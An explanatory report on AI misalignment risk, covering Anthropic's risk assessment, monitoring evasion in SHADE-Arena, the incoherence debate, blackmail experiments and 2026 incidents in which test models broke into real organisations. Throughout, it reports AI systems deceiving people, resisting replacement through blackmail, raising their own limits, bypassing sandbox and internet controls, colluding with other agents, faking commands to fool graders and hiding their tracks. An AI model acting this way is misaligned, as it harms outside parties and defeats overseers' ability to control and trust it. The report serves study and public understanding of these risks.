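In its separate risk report, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is the risk that the model, acting on its own, makes a later disaster more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research, planting security flaws that later models could exploit, or copying itself to an outside computer. The report does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

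### Attempts and successes

In its risk report, Anthropic separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The first estimate draws on behavioural tests and records of real use. The second depends on Anthropic's monitoring and security, and on how well the model could get around them. Anthropic does not put a number on either estimate, but rates the strength of each reason for reassurance. Across six routes to harm, it rates every reason as moderate or weak.

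Estimates of how often a model attempts harm and how often it succeeds need to be considered together. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, model A attempts harm in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and succeeds 1% of the time, while model B attempts it in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and succeeds 50% of the time. People trust B more, so they give it ten times as much work. The two models then make the same number of attempts, but B causes harm 50 times as often.

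| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million tasks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Successes per million tasks | 10 | 50 |
| Tasks performed | 1 million | 10 million |
| Total attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total successes | 10 | 500 |

Model B attempts harm on a tenth as many of its tasks as model A, but it is five times as dangerous per task. Because B is also used more widely, it does 50 times as much harm in total, assuming each successful attempt does equal damage. Counting only attempts would miss this increase, since each model makes 1,000. B's developer would have to reduce its attempts to 1 in 500,000 tasks to bring its total harm down to A's.

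B's developer also gets less warning. A fails about 99 times for every success, so its developer has many chances to notice the problem before anything goes wrong, whereas B fails only about once for every success.

Anthropic has published attempt and success rates for one kind of misbehaviour. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, so that it could download data and take a shortcut. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, or roughly one attempt in five. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task. Figures for one model can't show whether success is becoming more common, but they do show that a model can misbehave very rarely and still succeed fairly often when it tries.

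A more capable model may also be better at hiding what it does. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, earlier Claude models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote out long reasoning, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable change, but still thinks the model probably could not carry out complex covert tasks reliably.

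Some of Anthropic's confidence depends on Mythos Preview not knowing the weaknesses in the company's monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat that monitoring, and it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find such weaknesses without being told about them. That is reasonable for this model, but a more capable successor might find them on its own.

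Anthropic also argues that a model which attempts harm once will probably do so again, which gives monitors another chance to catch it. If a model has many good opportunities and decides on each one independently, the chance that it makes exactly one attempt, rather than none or several, is at most about 37%. The argument works best when people can reverse the damage from the first attempt. It is less reassuring if the model steals its own weights, because catching a second theft would not recover the first copy.

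### An uneven trend

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview did not continue with every later model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, but better than every other earlier Claude model. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic described its successor, Mythos 5.1, as a "slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour compared with one of the company's Opus models. These differences are small, but they are evidence against the idea that models automatically behave better as they advance.

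Deliberate training probably explains much of the improvement in Mythos Preview. After seeing early versions misbehave in internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that tempted the model to give itself extra permissions, clean up files destructively or go beyond its instructions, and penalised it for doing so. The company avoided copying its evaluations or the real situations in which the problems had appeared, so improvement in those situations suggests the model had learned something general. The final version was also much less prone to severe incidents. Because this happened during the development of one model, it is better evidence that developers can change a model's tendencies than that greater ability changes them.

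Falling rates may also be poor evidence about misbehaviour that evaluators rarely test. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work, oversell it and invent nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The essay draws mostly on experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and its author admits to using AI in ways that probably make these problems more common or more visible. Even so, a model could improve on tests of dramatic misconduct and still mislead people about whether it had finished their work, which could be dangerous if they relied on it for safety research.

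### Consistent wrong aims or incoherence

The danger also depends on whether a model's failures serve a common purpose. A system that consistently pursued the wrong aim could combine many small acts into a large harm, while one that failed erratically would be more likely to cause accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated which kind of failure becomes more common as models get more capable and tasks get longer. The title comes from an earlier suggestion by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent beings tend to behave less coherently.

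They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high has bias. One that gives a different reading each time you step on it has variance. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

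An incoherence of 0 means that a model's errors are completely consistent, and 1 means that they are completely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

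Difficulty explains part of this, because models reason for longer on harder questions. To reduce the effect of difficulty, the researchers split repeated attempts at the same task into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate. But this doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may write more when its reasoning is already confused.

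The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. In the larger models, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

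If incoherence is the main problem, averaging repeated answers can help. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a company's database.

### What incoherence leaves out

Critics object mainly to the definition. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper and its publicity blur a technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. The mathematics for the programming problems supports this complaint. Each solution either passes or fails a given software test. If a model passes that test in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, its error is $1-q$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so

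$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{q(1-q)}{1-q} = q$$

A model that passes a test 90% of the time is therefore 90% incoherent on that test, and one that always fails is perfectly coherent, even if it fails from ignorance rather than a wrong aim. A model that improves from never passing to usually passing also becomes more incoherent by this measure, though most people would call it more reliable. This makes the measure a poor way to compare the aims of strong and weak models. It doesn't explain the link between incoherence and longer tasks, since models generally pass fewer tests when the work is harder.

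Inconsistent failures can also have different causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three of these causes, each needing a different remedy.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more important limit, which is that they believe training in their tasks rewarded behaviour close to what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model may learn to pursue it consistently, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias would eventually account for most of the error. Their results therefore don't rule out the danger that MIRI describes, in which a system competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

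The incidents with Mythos Preview don't fit well into either category. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the tasks people had given it and had no unrelated hidden goal. Its aim was consistent and mostly harmless, but it sometimes pursued it recklessly. A model that does this could cause serious damage without planning to harm people, especially if it were very good at overcoming obstacles.

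### What each view can claim

The evidence that ability makes bad behaviour more damaging is much stronger than the evidence that ability produces it. Bad behaviour fell sharply between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and *PropensityBench* found no clear relationship between ability and bad behaviour in either direction. Mythos Preview still carried more risk than its predecessor, because its ability made failures more damaging and led people to give it more access. People who believe that general intelligence is the source of the danger can cite that increase in risk as support.

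People who judge risk by specific abilities and behaviours can reply that a general score would not have revealed these tendencies. Two models of similar ability may behave very differently, and further training can make a model behave better. But a count of warning behaviours would have ranked Mythos Preview as safer than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the riskier of the two. Evaluators who use such counts also need to consider the model's abilities and access.

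Inferring how stronger models will behave from weaker ones is riskier still. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that its earlier models showed no sign of pursuing dangerous hidden goals, but it gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger advance than previous releases. Its researchers had also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce models with subtle or consistent bad aims. They tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model, so Anthropic has limited confidence that the result applies to Mythos Preview. A strong enough model might also behave well for months to avoid being caught. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model did this without giving some earlier sign. It warns that small changes in training can alter the behaviour of later models, and expects to repeat its analysis whenever a new training run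 could plausibly change the conclusion.

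## How observed model behaviour compares with scenarios from fiction

In experiments, AI models have lied to people, tried to prevent their own replacement and escaped the environments where researchers had confined them. Machines in plays and films did all of this decades earlier. Models might resemble these fictional machines because the same steps are useful to both, as instrumental convergence would predict, or because the models learned from the stories.

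In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill almost everyone. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and begins killing the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. HAL tells one astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it, as Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* recounts. In the *Terminator* films, the military system Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off.

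| Behaviour | In fiction | Observed in a model | Setting | Motive | Competence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to operators | HAL hides the mission's purpose from the crew | GPT-4 told a hired worker, though not an operator, that it had poor eyesight | Safety test with a real worker | HAL had orders; GPT-4 had a task to finish | HAL ran a ship; GPT-4 needed a person to type for it | A crew; one worker |
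| Resisting replacement | HAL kills astronauts | Claude Opus 4 and other models threatened to expose an affair | Simulated company | HAL and the models both cited their assigned goals | HAL plotted in secret; the models used material planted for them | Several deaths; no real victim |
| Leaving confinement | Skynet spreads through the world's computers | OpenAI's o1-preview reached a system outside its test area | Hacking test on an isolated network | Skynet wanted to survive; o1-preview had to fetch a file | Skynet was unstoppable; o1-preview used a badly configured system | The world; one test network |
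| Seeking power | The robots in *R.U.R.* take over the world | The AI Scientist gave itself more running time | Research computer with few safeguards | The robots wanted to rule; the AI Scientist had an experiment to finish | The robots won a war; the AI Scientist's edits were easy to spot | The world; two extra hours |

The models differ from fictional machines, or at least from HAL, much more in competence and scale than in motive. HAL doesn't hate the crew and says it is protecting its mission, which is roughly the reason some of the models gave. Competence and scale also change as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company, which already went well beyond anything in the table.

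People have often exaggerated the story of GPT-4 lying about its eyesight. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that GPT-4 had failed to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it went to the hiring site TaskRabbit and tricked a worker into solving it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls this version "wildly misleading". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers had provided a TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone. One of them also clicked the links and typed the messages, because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web. But the model itself chose to lie. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse.

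### Why alarming acts stop seeming alarming

Scott Alexander argued in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that no AI behaviour will seem frightening once a real AI has done it. He based this on two episodes from that year.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, proposes ideas about machine learning, writes code to test them and turns the results into papers. Its creators limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment took too long, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, it added a command that relaunched its own program, and the copies multiplied until someone intervened. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper describing the system, says that it ran with minimal sandboxing, meaning that little separated its code from the rest of the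 computer.

The programmer Jimmy Koppel, whom Alexander quotes, was unimpressed by claims that the AI Scientist had gone rogue. The system's coding tool shows a language model an error message and prompts it for a fix. When the error was that the program had run out of time, the model removed the time limit. The system also repaired an error that occurred because its creators had forgotten to make a folder for the results of one set of experiments, which fits this account.

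The other episode involved o1-preview, an OpenAI model nicknamed Strawberry. OpenAI was testing whether it could break into a protected computer and retrieve hidden text. The target failed to start because of a set-up mistake. The model scanned the network, found the service that controlled the test computers and used it to start the target. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) notes that OpenAI apparently ran the test on an isolated network, so the model couldn't easily have reached the outside world. Alexander attributes the episode to the testers telling a hacking AI to hack and forgetting to exclude themselves as a target.

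Alexander says that around 2010 it was easy to describe a dangerous AI. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators never programmed or wanted, and edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. AI systems have now done all of these things, and each case looked dull once somebody explained it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage, and people treated this as a funny bug.

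Alexander compares how people judge evidence of dangerous AI to the history of tests for intelligence. People once thought a machine would have to be intelligent to hold a human conversation, win at chess or work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Whenever a machine succeeded, they looked at how it worked, found search, statistics or pattern matching, and decided the test was bad. Alexander suspects that intelligence is always made of parts that don't look intelligent. If danger is similar, a dangerous system could consist entirely of habits that look like ordinary bugs. He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and treats this as a routine job for the security department.

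His prediction has held up only partly. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed an AI expert who still rejects the warnings of catastrophe after the year's incidents with rogue agents. A month later, the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, said he had become alarmed, though he used to think that young researchers who studied rogue AI were wasting their talent. He credits the experts' ten-year record of correct predictions rather than any single event. This fits Alexander's remark that one advance in isolation looks like a gimmick, while many together make the doubters look as if they keep changing their standards.

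### Waiting for a warning shot

Many sceptics say they will worry about AI after a "warning shot", a failure that reveals the danger without doing serious harm. Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, objects that this definition is circular, because in practice a failure counts as a warning shot only if it convinces the sceptic. A sceptic can call a harmless failure a minor bug, and people would call a seriously harmful one a disaster.

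Gwern expects real warning shots to look clumsy and even adorable, like a small child who threatens to kill you. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be normal, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about AI. The Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people made memes about it and Microsoft patched it. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of such near misses, each of which had led staff to believe that nothing bad would happen.

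People can avoid the circularity by specifying the event in advance. Air traffic controllers, for example, record a loss of separation whenever two aircraft come closer than a fixed distance, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. But the signs Alexander lists were also fairly specific, and people stopped counting them once they appeared.

Discounting a warning sign after it appears can be reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that 90% of dangerous systems would remove their own time limits but only 10% of safe ones would. If the system removes its limit, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 50% to 90%. If they then learn that 80% of harmless coding tools do the same when a time limit appears as an error, the chance falls to about 53%. This revision is justified if the 80% comes from studying harmless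 tools, but not if it comes from a wish to explain the case away.

### Whether the dull explanations are right

Everything a computer does has some mundane cause, so a mundane explanation will always be available. A good explanation should also predict when the behaviour will stop. Koppel's account implies that the AI Scientist would have left its time limit alone if the limit had been written as a rule in its instructions instead of shown as an error. This prediction would be easy to test, but *PropensityBench* gives some reason to doubt it, since models in that study used tools that their instructions had clearly forbidden.

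Alexander's explanation of the o1-preview episode is probably correct, but it isn't very comforting. If an AI uses any method that nobody has ruled out, a more capable one will find more such methods. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and also said it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Both can be true, since Soares's argument for danger doesn't depend on the malice that Alexander's explanation rules out.

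Nor does a system need to have read any science fiction to behave like this. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of AI systems surprising their creators, and mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Several of the systems had never processed a sentence:

- In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders removed ramps from the play area by pushing them through the walls at exactly the right angle.
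- In the video game *StarCraft II*, AI players learned to run outside the area where they had control. The game's own program then took over and fought for them.
- In an experiment from 2001, researchers tested self-copying programs in an isolated environment and discarded any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test and play dead during it.

A search for whatever scores well can be enough to make a model escape a boundary or hide an ability from testers. Blackmail is harder to explain this way, because it requires knowing what people are ashamed of and what they will do to keep it secret.

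### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known example comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the set-up. A model manages the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge, has a goal, and can send emails by itself. It reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

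Anthropic tested sixteen leading models on scenarios involving blackmail and other corporate sabotage, and found harmful behaviour in models from all the main developers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These figures don't estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, where Anthropic said it had never seen this happen. The company had reported an earlier version of the test when it released Opus 4. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes its explanation that the model's only options in that version were blackmail or accepting replacement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe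 to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

Anthropic chose the scenario partly because it was dramatic, and models are more likely to associate a dramatic scenario with fiction. But the models could have accepted being replaced, and they usually did not. The study is good evidence that the models were willing to blackmail someone under these conditions, but it gives little indication of how often such conditions will arise.

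One model's written reasoning sounds a lot like HAL. The model, whose assigned goal was to serve American interests, wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, that using the affair might count as blackmail, and that the stakes were high enough to justify it. The model may have worked out for itself why survival was useful, or it may have been imitating HAL. The transcript alone can't show which explanation is correct.

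### Tracing the cause

Researchers at Anthropic later ran experiments to find out. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses about Claude 4:

1. The training that was supposed to make the model helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour.
2. Training for other abilities was having harmful side effects.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI.

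They concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test put it in charge of an email account and let it act.

To test the other explanations for the blackmail, researchers gave versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning and found that the models' behaviour kept improving. This is decent evidence that safety training wasn't rewarding blackmail, but weaker evidence about side effects from training in other abilities, because the experiment used only harmlessness training.

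In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had taught the model how a character called Claude behaves, and that the model sometimes stopped playing that character. They suggest it then treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way it predicted such a story would go.

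If a model's expectations about how AIs behave come from fiction, different stories should change them. Kutasov and colleagues generated stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. A comparison model received only the transcripts. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less when tested. The Next Web reported that the characters in Anthropic's training data faced the same kinds of scenario as the test, but Kutasov and colleagues say the stories did not target blackmail or similar temptations. This makes the result more impressive, because the model had to apply a general lesson about AIs to a situation the stories hadn't covered.

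A larger set of documents discussing the constitution, combined with positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

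### Training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues had first tried the obvious solution of training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of situations resembling the test. The figures below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, so their starting point differs from the 65% above, which is for blackmail alone.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
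|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |

The small improvement from 22% to 15% surprised the researchers because every example showed an AI doing the right thing in almost the same situation. To get better examples, they told the model that wrote them to think about ethics and openness, then deleted that instruction before training. The new examples contained the same decisions but more discussion of why they were right.

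Training models on situations like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test itself, but not on a broader set of measures that the researchers had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

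The researchers got better results from a less direct method, which was to write conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act with less human approval. The AI isn't under threat and has nothing to gain. Yet training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the three tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and the model also did better on the broader measures. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

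### How much science fiction explains

News reports made a stronger claim than the research supports. The Next Web reported in a headline that Claude had learned to blackmail from stories about evil AI. Felton (2026), in *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil*, similarly connected Claude's behaviour to the way science fiction portrays AI. The experiments support only the conclusion that a model may fall back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this. They added good stories without removing the bad ones, and an improvement from adding good stories doesn't show that the bad ones caused the behaviour.

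Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small models (6.9 billion weights) from scratch with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. So what people write about AI can affect how it behaves, though the experiment covered discussion of AI in general, not just fiction.

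Some of the text that models imitate is probably factual. Gwern argues that every article and screenshot about Sydney taught later models to imitate it, and reports examples from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. News about the blackmail study could likewise teach models to imitate the behaviour it describes, or help them recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore used models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the study.

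Models may also have learned blackmail from ordinary human behaviour. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that blackmail is an extreme form of bargaining, on a continuum with ultimatums, debt traps and treaties that strong countries impose on weak ones. Human writing describes many such deals. A model that knows an opponent's secret and faces a threat to its existence may do what people in that position have often done.

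Changing the name affects the model's behaviour without changing the bargaining position, which suggests that expectations about AI play at least some part. The success of the stories is harder to interpret, because they may have taught ethical reasoning as well as a better image of AI. Researchers could learn more by rewriting the scenario so that a human employee is about to lose her job, and asking the model to continue the story from her point of view. If she blackmailed Johnson about as often as the AI did, science fiction would be a much less likely explanation.

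### Whether role-play is harmless

Quanta Magazine's essay argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Polvinen (2026) quotes its conclusion that today's systems "show no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires" and that the stories amount to marketing. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also blames the industry for the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that doesn't determine whether the results are correct, and Anthropic's study covered its competitors' models as well as its own.

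Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models show only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romance. In biology, a deceiver gains something at the expense of whoever it deceives. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't intend anything, but its genes spread if the patterns fool predators. In his view, once a company has released a language model, nothing about the model's future depends on whether it fools anyone. He admits that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

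The explanation that Claude was completing a familiar plot when it threatened to expose an affair is a good reply to people who think it was afraid to die. It matters much less to the person who receives the threat, because an email exposing the affair does the same damage either way. A model that is acting out a story may still cause real harm if it has access to real systems and can't tell fiction from reality.

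Whether a model is playing a part affects what it will do next. A system with a lasting goal of its own might pursue that goal in every job and hide it when necessary. One that is only playing a part should stop when the scene changes, which makes a long secret plan less likely. But it may also start playing one whenever real events resemble a story, as they can when a company replaces its software or an employee writes an indiscreet email. If good behaviour depends partly on the name Claude, tests under that name could also make the model look safer than it will be under the names companies often give their own AI assistants.

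Safety training may not remove this problem completely. Experimental models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what the model itself believed. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character.

Sornette and colleagues also reject the idea that blackmail shows a model is evil. They think the danger is that AI can use familiar human tactics faster and more widely than people can. A model could search thousands of inboxes in an afternoon, while a human blackmailer needs time to find each secret and write each threat. They compare safety training to self-control, which often fails under pressure, and think hopes of eliminating such behaviour are largely illusory.

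Anthropic's later results are better. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee safety in situations they haven't tested. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Training on better stories may work well against behaviour learned from fiction, but it is unlikely to do much about an agent like o1-preview, which left its test area because it kept looking for a way to finish its task. Developers train agents to have this kind of persistence because customers want the work done.

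## Whether tests reveal dangerous behaviour before it causes harm

In 2026, persistence of this kind led AI models to break into real organisations' computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed incidents in which models attacked outside targets, and every one happened during a security test. Developers run such tests to find out what a model might do before it can hurt anyone, but in these cases the tests themselves made the attacks possible.

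### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic gave its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were not told which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

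After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four.

| Model | What it did | How it described its target | What ended the run |
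|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside party's systems and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Part of a simulated copy of the internet | It recognised a real company |
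| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | It ran out of time |

Anthropic's first interpretation was fairly reassuring. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. It also noted that Anthropic's newest model, the internal one, had stopped by itself.

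By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. But during the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing.

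The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When they added signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the rate at which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took unauthorised action about 45% of the time with or without those signs. When they added a message stating outright that it was dealing with a live public system, it always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

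Anthropic calls the second problem recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 was reckless without much self-deception, since it recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission. In reruns it acted against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23%, mostly just reading, when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and to zero when the operator gave a direct instruction.

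The internal model's decision to stop was also weaker evidence of good character than it had seemed. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they told it in advance that it could give up a broken task without penalty, it always backed off soon after its original target disappeared. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software had prevented it.

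Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Its evidence on what the models believed is less clear. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, tools for reading its internal activity found hints that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this result inconclusive because the tools can produce false explanations. Much of the analysis also relied on AI models to classify the transcripts. Anthropic was investigating its own products, which is one reason it gave METR access to investigate independently.

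### The incidents at AISI and OpenAI

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It ran an exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Faults in some of the tasks made them appear to have no legitimate solution, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

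Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

OpenAI's incident was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately set up an unauthorised message board, bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents had been working on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed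 on the message board.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents already had a method for working out the answers, though she had assumed they were trying to steal them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the automatic grader, which they thought would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI says that its grader made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

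Cotra and the other investigators found about 1,200 agents using the message board, 700 of which worked together on the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents did this to fool the grader, but the same trick could mislead a person reading the record. Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing in its four incidents therefore does not extend to AISI's incident or OpenAI's.

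Some agents left the message board after recognising that others were attacking real systems, and one tried to stop a transfer of private data. Another had doubts about attacking Hugging Face but went ahead after taking another agent's post of the word "GO" as authorisation. Testing the hesitant agent alone might not have revealed how easily another agent could overcome its doubts.

### Whether behaviour, ability or access was the missing information

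Anthropic had already reported milder cases of the same behaviour, in which Claude models talked themselves into breaking rules. In a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details during other work. However, Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing did not warn it of misalignment this severe.

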